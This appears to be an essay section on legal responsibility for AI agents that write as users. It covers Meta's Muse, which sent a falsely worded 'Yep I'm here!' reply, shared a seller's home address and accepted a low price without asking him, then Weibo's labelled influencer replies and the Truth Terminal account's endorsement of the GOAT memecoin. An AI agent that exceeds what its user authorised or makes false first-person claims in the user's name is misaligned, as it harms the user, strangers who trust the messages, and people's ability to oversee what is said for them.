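By this standard, Muse clearly went too far with the visit and probably with the price. Robb's complaint about permission is weakest on the address, even though that got the headlines, but the address could be the most dangerous part for someone else. Robb lives in a building with security, whereas a seller hiding from a violent former partner could be seriously harmed because of the same reply.

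Arntz (2026) concludes in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its user to a meeting. Freedom of the Press Foundation mentions a technology columnist whose private messages Muse reportedly read without explicit permission, but two stories are little evidence of how often this happens, given the 3 million first-week downloads Arntz cites. If Meta's finding is correct, Robb's case shows that the problem can arise without a malfunction. Robb says Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

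### "Yep I'm here!"

Even if Robb had authorised Muse to handle every part of the sale, the message would still have been false, because he wasn't there. Muse later called the message its "auto-reply", so it may have come from something like a template, with no attempt to find out where Robb was. A language model can also produce such a sentence without a template, because it is the natural answer to a buyer who asks whether anyone is in.

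The message did less harm than you would expect from its fame. The buyer had already made the drive and waited 12 minutes when it arrived. He left 11 minutes later, so at most it wasted 11 minutes of his time and irritated him a good deal.

It is harder to say who told the falsehood. The "I" in the sentence meant Robb, and it would have been a lie if he had typed it himself while somewhere else. But a legal claim for deceit requires a person who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Robb did not know the message existed, and there is no sign that anyone at Meta did, so it seems that nobody lied to the buyer, even though he was told something false.

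A claim that does not depend on knowledge would be more likely to succeed. Under the UK taskforce's test, for example, a person can be liable for an AI's statement if they have held it out as their own. A first-person message from Robb's personal account about where he was standing looks like his own statement to anyone who reads it, and he had let the program send such messages. Robb could reply that he allowed Muse to answer questions about a keyboard and never adopted a statement about his whereabouts. That is a fair point about his intentions, but the buyer could not have known them.

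Muse apologised and offered to try again before Robb knew that anything had gone wrong, which added another statement and another commitment in his name. The apology is unlikely to hurt him in court, because under Ontario's Apology Act an apology made by a person or on their behalf is not an admission of fault. The buyer gave Robb a negative rating because he thought Robb had stood him up. The rating may matter more to someone who sells often. In March Meta (2026) had announced AI-written summaries at the top of Marketplace profiles, which include the seller's rating.

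### Who the buyer thought he was writing to

Robb doesn't seem to have wanted to deceive anybody. Muse writes from the user's account, and someone who switches it on to avoid haggling has little reason to consider how the replies look to buyers. The concealment therefore resulted mostly from Meta's design, although Robb, unlike the buyer, knew that a program was answering.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026), a study of an agent among friends, helps to describe what the buyer was missing. Borges built an agent named Liv on Anthropic's model Claude, gave it a picture, a phone number and a personality based on his own humour and way of communicating, and put it in his WhatsApp and Signal groups for two months. The study draws on his own experience as builder and user, a method called autoethnography, and on twelve structured interviews with people in the groups. One friend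 was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby.

Borges and Gill name four effects such an agent has on a group chat. One is *delegation legibility*, or how well other people can tell what the owner has handed over to the agent. In the keyboard sale, the buyer could not tell. Robb might have dictated a reply, approved a draft with one tap, or been across town while Muse wrote and sent it, and the buyer would have seen the same words under the same name. How involved Robb was matters to a buyer deciding whether to get into a car.

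The study is small and has no comparison group. Borges observed his own agent and his own friends, and he and Gill call the result preliminary. The study cannot show how often people misjudge who is writing to them. Less evidence is needed to show that it is hard to tell from a message whether someone delegated the writing, because the text does not record how it was written.

Liv's case was also easier, because the agent appeared under its own name and the friend who objected to the photo addressed her complaint to Liv. The buyer had no separate name to address. Even a short notice that an assistant was replying would have given him reason to ask whether the owner was really at home.

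Borges and Gill's main recommendation concerns consent. They argue that agreeing to have an agent in a conversation is different from agreeing to let it process and store everyone's messages, and that existing rules treat the two as the same. The buyer was already sending his messages through a Meta service, but he had agreed to neither. His messages went into a program that stores information for Robb, and Meta by default uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation. That could include what a buyer writes.

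### Was the low price binding?

Robb and the buyer made amends, so a court is unlikely to decide whether Robb had to sell at the price Muse accepted. Suppose, though, that the buyer had insisted on the sale and that Ontario law applied because Robb lives there.

Whether two people have a contract depends on what each could reasonably take the other's words to mean. The buyer offered a price, and Robb's account accepted it and told the buyer where to come. Robb's belief that Muse would ask him first would not count, because the buyer could not have known about it. Robb's best argument is that people on Marketplace do not consider themselves bound until they have seen the item and paid for it, which is quite plausible for a second-hand keyboard.

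Apparent authority fits the case badly because it depends on what outsiders believe about a representative, and this buyer thought he was dealing with Robb himself. A court would more likely reach the same result by treating messages that Robb let a program send from his account as Robb's own. A minimum price stored in Muse's settings would not have protected Robb either, just as private instructions did not protect Thomas Edison's record company.

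Some statutes also cover programs that make contracts. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing the action at the time, which describes Muse well. The act allows such a program to form a contract with a person, and most American states have a similar rule in their versions of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under these laws, a contract can exist even if no human accepted the offer. They are much less clear about whose contract it is, or what happens when the program goes beyond what its user wanted. American federal law on electronic signatures makes this gap explicit, because it requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person to be bound.

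The Ontario act also has a rule about mistakes, but it would not help Robb. In some circumstances, it releases a person who makes a serious error while dealing with somebody else's program, such as typing the wrong price, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. The rule protects the buyer, but not a seller whose own program makes a bad deal.

So Robb would probably have been bound, provided the messages amounted to a firm deal. An absurdly low price might have changed that, because courts do not generally let people exploit a mistake they know the other side has made, but an ordinary low offer is far from absurd. Little money was at stake, because a disappointed buyer can usually claim about the difference between the agreed price and the cost of a similar item elsewhere. But Meta gave selling a car as an example of what Muse can do in its launch statement, and a reply like this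 one in a car sale could cost the seller thousands.

### The wasted journey

If there was a contract, the buyer's simplest claim is against Robb, who was not there to hand over the keyboard. The buyer would not have to prove that anyone was careless, and he could ask for his wasted travel costs instead of the lost bargain. Without a contract, he would need something like the negligence claim that Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada. That would be difficult because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss unless the two sides have a special relationship, and a man selling a keyboard has a much weaker relationship with a buyer than an airline has with its passenger.

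A claim against Meta would be harder still, since the buyer had no agreement with Meta about Muse and the messages carried Robb's name. The German decisions on Grok and Google's AI Overviews support different answers. The Hamburg court relied on who ran the account, which suggests Robb would be responsible, while the Munich court's emphasis on who controlled the system that wrote the text suggests it would be Meta. Both courts were deciding whether to stop damaging statements, so their rulings give little guidance on who should pay for the petrol used in a half-hour drive.

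The buyer can reasonably turn to Robb first, because he knew of no one else and Robb chose to let a program sell for him. But Robb should then be able to pass much of the cost on to Meta. Robb could have read the prompt more suspiciously, or named a public meeting place, as Arntz recommends, but only Meta could have built a prompt that separated answering a question from inviting a stranger to a seller's home. Every other seller who used Muse depended on the same design. Meta's plan to reword the prompt, like Aesthetify's quick repair of its chatbot, shows that the company was the one able to make the change, though it is not an admission of fault.

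If Meta's terms for Muse make users solely responsible for what it does, Robb would find it hard to recover anything from Meta, although consumer law might limit the effect of those terms. Meta adopted terms like this for Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents that it acquired, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Such terms would not by themselves take away any claim the buyer had, because an agreement between Robb and Meta cannot give up somebody else's rights.

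Link, a payment service built by Stripe, protects Muse's users against damage, loss and price drops on eligible purchases that Muse makes for them. In its launch statement, Meta offers no comparable protection to a person who buys from Muse and finds nobody at home.

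## Weibo's labelled AI replies on behalf of influencers

On Weibo, a Chinese platform for short public posts, a program uses influencers' accounts to reply to people, with a tag reading "AI Agent" next to the account name. By contrast, the buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard could not tell that a program was answering him, because Meta's Muse wrote as if it were the seller. Researchers have studied how thousands of the influencers' followers behaved after the replies began, so the evidence here is much broader than a single sale or angry blog post.

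### An agent with an on-off switch

In 2024, Weibo offered its top influencers an AI agent that picks some of the comments on their posts and replies to them. Successful influencers often get hundreds or thousands of comments on a post, far too many to answer (Levitt, 2026, *Do AI replies help influencers engage with their audience?*). When an influencer posted about a carrot juice and a follower wrote that they liked the tomato flavour, the agent agreed that tomato was great and suggested trying something different next time.

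The replies come from VibeThinker, a language model that Weibo developed. Weibo trained it on comments that had attracted many likes, replies and reposts, and it also learns each influencer's style from their past posts.

*When Influencers Delegate Replies*, a study by Zhang, Gao and colleagues in *Information Systems Research*, describes how little control influencers have over the agent. They can't approve or edit a reply before it appears, choose which comments or users the agent answers, or change how quickly it responds. They can read the replies afterwards, write their own, and decide whether to use the feature. The influencer is therefore the principal and the account holder, while Weibo is the operator, the provider and the platform. Robb had more control, since he could tell Muse what to sell and where buyers should collect it.

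### Comparing followers with and without a reply

Zhang and colleagues studied whether an AI reply encourages followers to keep commenting or discourages them. They identified 225 influencers who switched on the feature in July or August 2024 and took the 448 posts that these influencers published on their first day with it. The sample contained 22,645 comments on those posts. At the reply rate of about 5% that Levitt gives, roughly 1,100 of the comments got an answer. For each day of the two months, the researchers counted the posts each commenter had commented on.

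A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because the influencers posted more often once they had the agent, which gave all their followers more to comment on. The researchers instead used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose that followers who got a reply went from commenting on two posts a week to three, while followers who got none went from two to two and a quarter. The extra quarter would presumably have happened anyway, so the researchers would attribute only the remaining three-quarters of a post to the reply.

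This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Nobody can observe that directly, but the groups had not diverged significantly in the 17 days before the reply. People also got their replies on different days, so the ordinary calculation can compare someone who gets a reply with someone who already has one, which distorts the result. The researchers repeated the analysis with two methods designed to avoid this and still found an increase.

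The agent might also have chosen the keenest followers, who would have kept commenting anyway. The researchers therefore matched people who got a reply with similar people who didn't, using traits such as number of followers, past activity, gender and paid membership, as well as the length and timing of the comment. They used two matching methods, one of which left the groups noticeably different in how soon after the post people had commented. The other balanced the groups well on every trait and produced a larger effect.

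They also looked for predictors of who would get a reply, including a comment's tone and its author's earlier activity, and found none that were significant. Weibo hasn't published how the agent chooses comments, so it may still use a hidden criterion, but it seems unlikely that it simply favours keen followers.

### A real effect that shrank

People in the sample commented on 0.29 posts a day on average, or about two a week. An AI reply raised this by about 0.105 posts a day, or 36%. Science Says' *Use AI bots to reply to followers*, a summary of the study for marketers, puts the increase at 41%, and a statistical model for count data implies about 50%. The percentage evidently depends on the method, but all three estimates show a substantial increase from a single short reply.

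The effect lasted about two weeks and then gradually faded, according to data that ran to the end of 2024. An increase of 0.105 posts commented on per day adds up to about one and a half extra posts over two weeks.

Because the main sample covers each influencer's first day with the agent, some followers may have responded to the novelty. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on later posts:

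| Period | Influencers | Extra posts commented on per day |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2024 | The original 225 | 0.105 |
| July–August 2024, matched followers | The original 225 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| November–December 2024 | The same group | 0.028 |
| January–February 2025 | 91 who switched the feature on later | 0.016 |

Zhang and colleagues take the later results as evidence that the effect survives once people are used to the feature. It does survive, but it was about a quarter of its original size in late 2024 and less than a sixth among the later adopters. These samples may have had different starting averages, so the drop could be smaller in percentage terms. Still, a platform that expected the first summer's increase to continue would probably have been disappointed.

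The AI replies had a stronger effect among loyal followers and when a reply was relevant, prompt and close to the influencer's usual style. The effect was weaker for influencers who made money from their accounts and for those who posted about technology. Followers also responded more when the influencer had rarely answered people before, or when few other comments under the post had received an AI reply.

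The influencers themselves had replied under 168 of the 448 posts. An AI reply had no significant effect on later commenting when the influencer had replied first, but about twice the overall average effect when the agent had replied first. Followers seem to have treated the AI reply as a substitute for the influencer's attention, and to have valued it much less once the influencer had replied.

### What the tag told readers

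To check whether followers might have mistaken the replies for the influencer's own, the researchers showed 300 people in an online survey a Weibo post with a comment and a tagged reply, and asked who they thought had written the reply. Of these, 83% correctly believed that AI had generated it entirely, with little or no involvement from the influencer.

That is good evidence that people who look at the tag understand it, but weaker evidence that followers notice it, because the survey pointed respondents to one reply and asked them directly about it. Someone scrolling through hundreds of comments on a phone may see the influencer's name and miss the tag. Even with the reply pointed out to them, about one respondent in six did not give the correct answer.

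Gao told Levitt that followers know a machine wrote the reply but "still feel the human touch". He also said that an answer within a second puts people off because they realise a machine must have written it. But anyone who had noticed the tag would already know that. Perhaps people dislike being reminded that a program is answering even when they know it, or perhaps more of them miss the tag than the survey suggests.

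Every AI reply in the study was labelled, so the study can't show whether the label itself helped or did harm. Zhang and colleagues compared a labelled reply with no reply, which was the realistic alternative for most commenters, but not with an unlabelled AI reply or one the influencer had written. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) studied TikTok's introduction of labels for AI-generated content and ran six experiments of their own. They found that labels reduced engagement, mainly because viewers felt less connected to the creator and thought the creator had made less effort. The two results are compatible, since followers may prefer a labelled reply to silence but would have liked it better without the label. If so, influencers and platforms have a commercial reason to leave the label off.

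People may also comment more without welcoming the bots. Weibo has run a separate bot, Comment Robot, since July 2023. It comments on people's posts without being asked, under its own name, so nobody needs a tag to recognise it. Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024) describes an account, named for the robot's "victims", that users set up to collect its inappropriate remarks. Yet an earlier study of this bot, summarised in INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), found that its comments made other people more likely to engage with a post, although they did not lead users to post more overall.

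Many of Comment Robot's critics wanted a way to stop it. TMTPost's *为了在评论区里找个活人，人类对AI宣战了* (2026), a Chinese article about the backlash, reports that the comedian Pang Bo found the well-hidden setting that blocks one of Weibo's bots. He announced that his comment section would remain a refuge for humanity. Two minutes later, the official account of Qwen, another chatbot, congratulated him and called it "our" refuge.

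Hobbyists have released AI commenters, such as "Big Fat Fish", on the video site Bilibili, and some viewers use a browser extension to hide them. Lucia (2026), in *AI agent accounts on Bilibili and beyond*, suggests that platforms offer such controls themselves, along with labels that distinguish characters run by humans from more autonomous agents.

### Errors, promises and the influencers' own view

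Zhang and colleagues measured engagement, but not how often the agent said something false, promised something in the influencer's name or embarrassed the influencer. They also did not ask the influencers what they thought of the replies or find out how closely the influencers read them.

In one of their quality checks, human coders rated 300 randomly chosen AI replies to test an automated measure of relevance. The coders put 117 replies, or 39%, in the lowest category, which covers replies that miss the point and stock phrases such as "Thanks for your support!". For example, one follower asked under a post about a photo printer whether there would be a giveaway, and another asked what was in a gift pack that people could win by reposting. The agent only wished each of them luck.

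These answers are useless but safe. A slightly more helpful agent might have said there would be a giveaway, or made up the contents of the pack. A relevance score would not have caught the error, and could even have been high, because a confident false answer is specific and on topic. The risk is greater under advertisements, where a follower may spend money because of a reply. The researchers found that AI replies also increased engagement with sponsored posts.

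The influencers' views can only be guessed from their behaviour. The 225 who switched the feature on are a small fraction of the 6,284 verified influencers in the researchers' data, but only some of those were eligible, and others joined later. Influencers with large followings were more likely to adopt the agent, probably because they had the most comments to answer. Elsewhere, some creators have sought out such help. Digiday reports that three were experimenting with agents that answer fans, and had uploaded their own writing to make the agents sound like them.

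### What people want from a program that speaks as them

*Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) reports 38 interviews with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about how they would feel about such a program. It defines a *clone* as an AI system built from a person's data that responds to others on social media as that person would. First, 14 people considered eight ideas for clones of themselves, including one that would react to friends' posts and answer their comments. Six of the 14 then supplied 100 messages each, from which the researchers built simple chatbots. Each of the six brought in three friends, who chatted with the clone for five minutes, knowing it was a clone. Finally, the six read and discussed the conversations.

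Many of the prospective owners liked the idea of keeping up with friends without constantly being online, but several of the friends said they would feel undervalued if someone left their side of the relationship to a program. This seems to contradict the Weibo results, perhaps because an influencer's followers don't expect the attention that a friend does. Interviews about an imaginary product are also a poor guide to what people will do when they get a reply.

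The owners mainly worried that a clone would misrepresent them, for example by claiming opinions they didn't hold or talking to a new colleague as if to a childhood friend. One test clone did invent an answer when a friend asked about the worst film it had ever seen. It named *The Room*, a popular answer online, but the friend knew that the owner had never watched it. Someone who knew the owner less well would probably have believed the answer. Many owners therefore wanted to supervise a clone directly, which Weibo's feature does not allow before a reply is public.

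When people imagined receiving a message, they almost always wanted to know if a clone had written it, and they most disliked the idea of a clone that secretly turned down invitations for its owner. Some were less eager to disclose the clone when they imagined owning it. If labelling were left to owners, recipients would therefore often not get the disclosure they want. Weibo's tag avoids this problem because it appears on every AI reply, whatever the influencer prefers.

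The owners all said that if their clone behaved badly, they would take responsibility and sort things out with the other person themselves. They usually also partly blamed the developers for building a clone that made the mistake. One participant said the clone's behaviour was "kind of on me" because they had consented to the clone.

The study was small, every participant was under 35, and everyone who tried a clone was a friend of its owner. Feeling that you should apologise to a friend is also different from accepting that you owe a stranger compensation. Even so, the participants' instinct to share the blame is a reasonable starting point for Weibo, although Weibo's influencers have much less control than the participants wanted for themselves.

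### Who answers for a tagged reply

Suppose the agent tells a follower that a rival influencer sells counterfeit goods. The follower can see that a machine wrote this and whose account it came from, but the "AI Agent" label doesn't show that Weibo chose which comment to answer, wrote the reply and prevented the influencer from checking it first. The follower could easily assume that the influencer had set up the agent and given it instructions, as the owner of the bicycle shop did. The survey covered who had written the reply, not who should answer for it, so the 83% figure doesn't show who readers think is responsible.

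The influencer has almost none of the control that a principal is expected to have under agency law. The German decisions do not bind Chinese courts, and they suggest different answers about who is responsible. The Munich court's reasoning about Google's AI Overviews would make Weibo responsible, because Weibo's system writes the replies. The Hamburg court's reasoning about Grok could also make the influencer responsible, as the account holder. But xAI ran both the account and the system in that case, so the judges did not have to consider the two roles separately.

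In the Hamm judgment, Aesthetify could change what its chatbot said, whereas an influencer on Weibo cannot change what the agent says. The influencer did choose to use the agent and benefits from the extra comments, which might be enough for an order to stop. That seems a poor basis for making them pay damages for the first false reply, which they could have prevented only by never using the feature. Weibo could have prevented it, for instance by stopping the agent from making claims about named people. Weibo also has an interest in busy comment sections. TMTPost reports that the platform lost 44 million monthly users between September 2023 and June 2026, and that advertising and marketing bring in about 84% of its revenue.

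The tag would probably protect an influencer better against a mistaken promise than against a false accusation. A follower who is told that a prize is on its way has less reason to treat this as the influencer's word if he knows the influencer had no part in the reply. That may not be enough, since Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada succeeded even though he knew he was talking to a chatbot. But Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, whereas most of what Weibo's agent writes is small talk. The tag doesn't help the rival accused of selling counterfeits, because followers can believe the accusation without thinking the influencer wrote it.

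An influencer who knows the agent is making false claims and leaves it switched on is in a much weaker position. But influencers may not find out quickly, because most of their followers are strangers to them. In interviews by Liu and colleagues, people said they would raise a clone's mistake with a close friend if it was serious, but would usually let it pass with a stranger, because the conversation would be awkward and the relationship wasn't worth the trouble.

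## Truth Terminal, an agent account that promoted a cryptocurrency

Truth Terminal is an X account that openly presents itself as an AI, so its followers didn't need a tag like Weibo's to know that a machine wrote the posts. In October 2024 it endorsed a cryptocurrency called GOAT, and within a week the token's total value rose from about $1.8 million to $300 million. The endorsement didn't mention that Andy Ayrey, who built and ran the agent, owned some of the tokens.

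### A model trained on the wrong examples

Burt Helm reported for The Information that Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. In March 2024 he set up two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus to talk to each other endlessly and published the conversations. In one, the models made up a religion around "goatse", an obscene picture that people shared on the early internet to shock each other.

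Ayrey then tried to make a model that talked like him by further training a version of Llama, Meta's downloadable language model, on his chats with Claude. CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* puts the training data at about 500 megabytes. According to Pirate Wires, which interviewed him in 2025, a mistake in his code gave far too much weight to moments when something he said made Claude refuse. The resulting model's output was crude and attention-seeking, and it kept returning to the goatse religion.

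He gave the agent an X account in the summer of 2024. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, which he called a research grant with no strings attached. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* reports that Andreessen owned no GOAT and had nothing to do with the coin.

### From a joke to a token

On October 10 the agent posted that it would keep writing about "Goatseus Maximus" until it had brought him into existence. Somebody then created a token with that name on Pump.fun, a site where anyone can issue a *memecoin*, a cryptocurrency based on a joke and worth whatever other people will pay for it. Creating the token cost less than $2, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024). X users replied to the agent with the token's address, and the next day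 it posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" (the network on which GOAT trades).

Nobody has publicly established who created the token, and Ayrey denies that he did. Lazar (2024) notes in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar. This is weak evidence, since the agent's posts had given thousands of other people the same idea.

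The price rose quickly and unevenly. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) gives $0.066 a token for October 25. That figure is almost certainly wrong, as it is about a tenth of what Lazar found on the same day. The opening value in the table comes from Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*.

| Time | Price or total value of GOAT | Source |
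|---|---|---|
| Launch | $4,000 in total | Squiffs |
| Before the agent's posts of October 11 | $1.8 million in total | CoinDesk |
| October 16 | $300 million in total | CoinDesk |
| October 20 | $0.52 a token | Lazar |
| Highest point up to October 25 | $0.85 a token, almost $900 million in total | Lazar |
| October 25 | About $0.70 a token | Lazar |
| Later peak | $1.3 billion in total | Pirate Wires |

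The totals multiply the latest price by the number of tokens, although nobody could sell all the tokens at that price. The blog amistrongeryet gives the example of someone who issues 150,000,001 coins and sells one to a friend for a dollar, which makes the remaining coins worth $150 million on paper. GOAT had far more buyers, though, and Lazar guessed that the agent's wallet could have sold its tokens for a good part of their listed value.

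### What Ayrey approved

Press reports describe Truth Terminal as anything from "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", in Squiffs's words, to an account whose every post a human approves. Ayrey's statements support the second description much better. According to CoinDesk, he said in July that he approved the posts before publication. He told CIP that he selects "branches", meaning he picks which of the model's possible continuations to follow. Lazar adds that Ayrey filtered out racism and decided which posts the agent would answer. DL News reports that he deleted only two posts, both showing the original obscene picture, but this is weak evidence of how many drafts he rejected.

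Ayrey also maintained that the agent "wrote all the tweets itself" and that he put no information into its prompts, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. The agent could have written every tweet while Ayrey chose which ones to publish, as a newspaper editor does with readers' letters. His position is therefore quite different from that of MJ Rathbun's operator, who said they had not read the attack on Scott Shambaugh before it appeared.

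### Praise that pays the operator

Lazar puts the agent's holding at about 1.93 million GOAT and Ayrey's at 1.25 million. The agent's tokens were worth just over $1 million at $0.52 each, which is why people called the agent the first AI millionaire. Ayrey's were worth about $875,000 at $0.70. Each ten-cent rise in the price added $125,000 to his holding and $193,000 to the agent's wallet, which he also controlled. He said that other people had given him his tokens and that he had not traded since the excitement began.

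Nobody has shown that Ayrey asked the agent to promote GOAT, and he may not have needed to. People who already owned the token tagged the agent in their posts. Those posts became part of the text the model used to write its next posts, so it wrote about GOAT. The attention brought in buyers, who then also had a reason to tag the agent. Bots on X also advertised new coins based on popular memes (X has since removed automated reply accounts). Squiffs, writing when GOAT had reached about $19 million, quotes Ayrey as saying that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" (promotion by someone who stands to gain).

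Other people tried the same method with other coins and sent hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth to the agent's wallet. Pirate Wires reports that the agent once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the agent into a bathtub with a microwave.

Agents that promote investments create a problem of *amplification*. A person praising an investment they own can write only so many posts, but an agent can post all day and reply to anyone who mentions the subject. The owner can collect the gain while truthfully saying that they didn't write the posts. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats Truth Terminal as the best-known case of an agent whose promotion raised the value of its own wallet.

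### Which rules require intent

Under American consumer law, a promotion can be deceptive even if no one meant to deceive. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the commission's Endorsement Guides explain how it applies that ban to endorsements. An endorser must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement, unless the audience would expect the connection. To prove deception, the commission only has to show that the message, or what it leaves out, is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision.

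The Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides call for endorsers to disclose material connections with a product's seller, but a memecoin has no seller in the way that a shampoo does. Its creator may disappear within an hour, and after that any owner could be a seller. Strangers who send an agent free tokens in the hope of a mention are fairly similar to a company that sends an influencer free shampoo. An operator who simply bought some tokens has no such connection, so the Guides fit that case badly, though the commission could still argue under section 5 of the FTC Act that hiding the interest was deceptive. It is also unclear whether an account that presents itself as a program counts as an endorser. Since 2023, the Guides have covered endorsers that only appear to be individuals, including invented characters.

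The rules against market manipulation mostly do ask about the state of mind:

| Rule | What it forbids | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Deceiving consumers, including by hiding a financial connection | None |
| Section 17(b) of the US Securities Act | Promoting a security for pay from its issuer or a dealer without disclosing the pay | Generally none |
| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Fraud in the trading of securities | Intent or recklessness |
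| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Fraud and manipulation in commodities, which several US courts have held to include cryptocurrencies | Intent or recklessness |
| Article 91 of the EU's crypto regulation, MiCA | Among other things, taking a position, voicing an opinion in the media and profiting from its effect without disclosing the conflict | That example mentions none |

The two securities rules probably don't apply to GOAT, because the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities. That leaves the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which has to show intent or recklessness. In 2021 it sued the software entrepreneur John McAfee, alleging that he had secretly bought cryptocurrencies, recommended them on Twitter and sold them as the price rose. He died before the case was decided, but it shows that the agency looks for a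 hidden position followed by a sale.

The European rule describes the amplification problem almost exactly, but its market-abuse provisions began to apply on December 30, 2024, more than two months after Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT.

### An operator who gives no instruction

Suppose an operator buys 100,000 tokens at two cents each and runs an agent that posts jokes. The operator never mentions the token to the agent. One night a fan mentions it, and the agent replies that the token is the future of comedy, then repeats this to forty other people. By morning the price is twelve cents, and the tokens the operator bought for $2,000 are worth $12,000.

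The fraud rules hardly applied to what the agent posted while its operator was asleep. Recklessness in this area of law means an extreme departure from ordinary care, close to actual knowledge, and owning a token while running a program that posts a lot hardly amounts to that. Section 5 could apply in principle, because it doesn't require knowledge. But the commission would have to show that forty jokes nobody had asked for were a commercial practice of the operator's, and it would have higher priorities.

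The operator then wakes up, reads the posts and leaves the agent running. They can no longer claim not to know what it says or how it affects the price. They could delete the replies, block the subject, or make the program add "my operator owns this token" to every post that mentions it, which would take a few minutes. Choosing to do none of this resembles ratification, since the operator now knowingly keeps the gain.

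Knowledge still isn't the same as intent to deceive. "The future of comedy" is an opinion, and American fraud law doesn't generally punish silence unless someone had a duty to speak. Much depends on what the operator does with the tokens. An operator who keeps them and says so publicly has a decent defence. But one who sells 20,000 tokens each time the agent praises them looks much like the defendant in the CFTC's complaint, and never having told the agent to do so would explain only how the scheme began. In the European Union, the undisclosed position and the profit might be enough for liability if a court treated the agent's opinion as the operator's.

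Ayrey could not really claim to have been asleep while the agent posted, since he was choosing its posts throughout. By Squiffs's figure, most of the token's rise came after Ayrey had remarked on the shilling. In his favour, he disclosed his holding, said he kept it low to avoid being swayed by greed, and promised not to sell until he had published a plan for the project. There is no sign that he sold during the rise. According to ChainCatcher, he acknowledged that he hoped to benefit from the token but thought it wrong to trade on what he knew about the agent.

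The one weakness of his disclosure was that he made it in his own name and not in the agent's endorsement. The Endorsement Guides expect a disclosure that is difficult to miss, and someone who saw only the agent's post would not have seen his.

### Whether an openly artificial account can mislead

A defender of Truth Terminal could argue that nobody was fooled. The account called itself a terminal, posted obscene jokes and recommended GOAT as "a funny meme", with no promise of returns. On this view, people who buy such a token know they are gambling on other people's enthusiasm and already assume that its promoter hopes to make money, so disclosing a financial interest would tell them almost nothing new.

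That is persuasive about some of the buyers, particularly the traders who tagged the agent to get it talking, since they were trying to use it on everyone else. But the price movements suggest that many buyers cared about facts they didn't have. Lazar recounts that GOAT plunged when someone wrongly concluded from a spelling mistake that a human was writing the posts. Buyers were evidently paying partly for the idea of an independent machine, so the word "AI" was more a selling point than a warning. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* also describes this appeal and points out that the idea was only half true, because Ayrey approved the posts.

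There was also confusion about who had made the token. DL News reports that GOAT doubled in a day after a popular X account said the agent had "spawned" it, which readers took to mean that the AI had created its own currency. Ayrey corrected this, and neither he nor the agent had started the token. The episode suggests that some buyers didn't understand what they were buying. It also makes it harder to say how much of the rise the agent's endorsement caused.

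Followers' gains and losses depended mainly on timing. A $100 purchase just before the endorsement was worth nearly $50,000 on paper when the price reached $0.85, while someone who bought at that price had lost about 18% by October 25. On October 24, the exchange Binance began offering bets on GOAT with up to 75 times leverage, at which a fall of about 1.3% wipes out the whole stake. No count of GOAT's winners and losers is available, but Fortune (2026) cites an analysis of Donald Trump's memecoin which found that most of the gains went to people who bought in the first hours. The people who bought GOAT that early included those who had coaxed the agent into promoting it.

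So the defence works against a complaint that the agent pretended to be human, but not against one from a follower who knew it was a machine and didn't know that the man choosing its posts owned the token. That follower would still have trouble recovering anything. Private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, and in a fraud claim they would have to prove that they bought because of the post and wouldn't have bought if they had known about his stake.

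### The foundation

In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the agent's intellectual property and wallet, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). He called it a short-term solution toward making the agent an autonomous entity. Pirate Wires explains that human custodians enable it to make contracts. The foundation and its custodians can therefore legally own property and make agreements, but the program still can't.

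That month the wallet sold some of its Fartcoin, another token inspired by the agent's posts, and used the proceeds to buy more GOAT, according to the crypto news site CoinGape. Ayrey also promised to give away his own GOAT when practical. By then he was losing interest in the coin business. He had been hacked, and he eventually built a filter that reduced the agent's dealings with crypto accounts. In March 2025, when the account had about 250,000 followers, Pirate Wires reported that he was trying to teach the agent kinder values. An undated entry in The Grid, a directory of crypto projects, lists the agent as live and "semi-autonomous".

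A follower harmed by the agent's posts can make a claim against the foundation, which has assets. Most agents have no such body behind them. But the foundation also creates the conflict of interest that Matthew Oliver warned of, because the agent now speaks for an owner whose wealth depends partly on what it says about GOAT. If Ayrey still picks the posts, putting the tokens in another name hasn't changed who decides what the agent publishes.

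## The rules of X, Reddit and Moltbook for agent accounts

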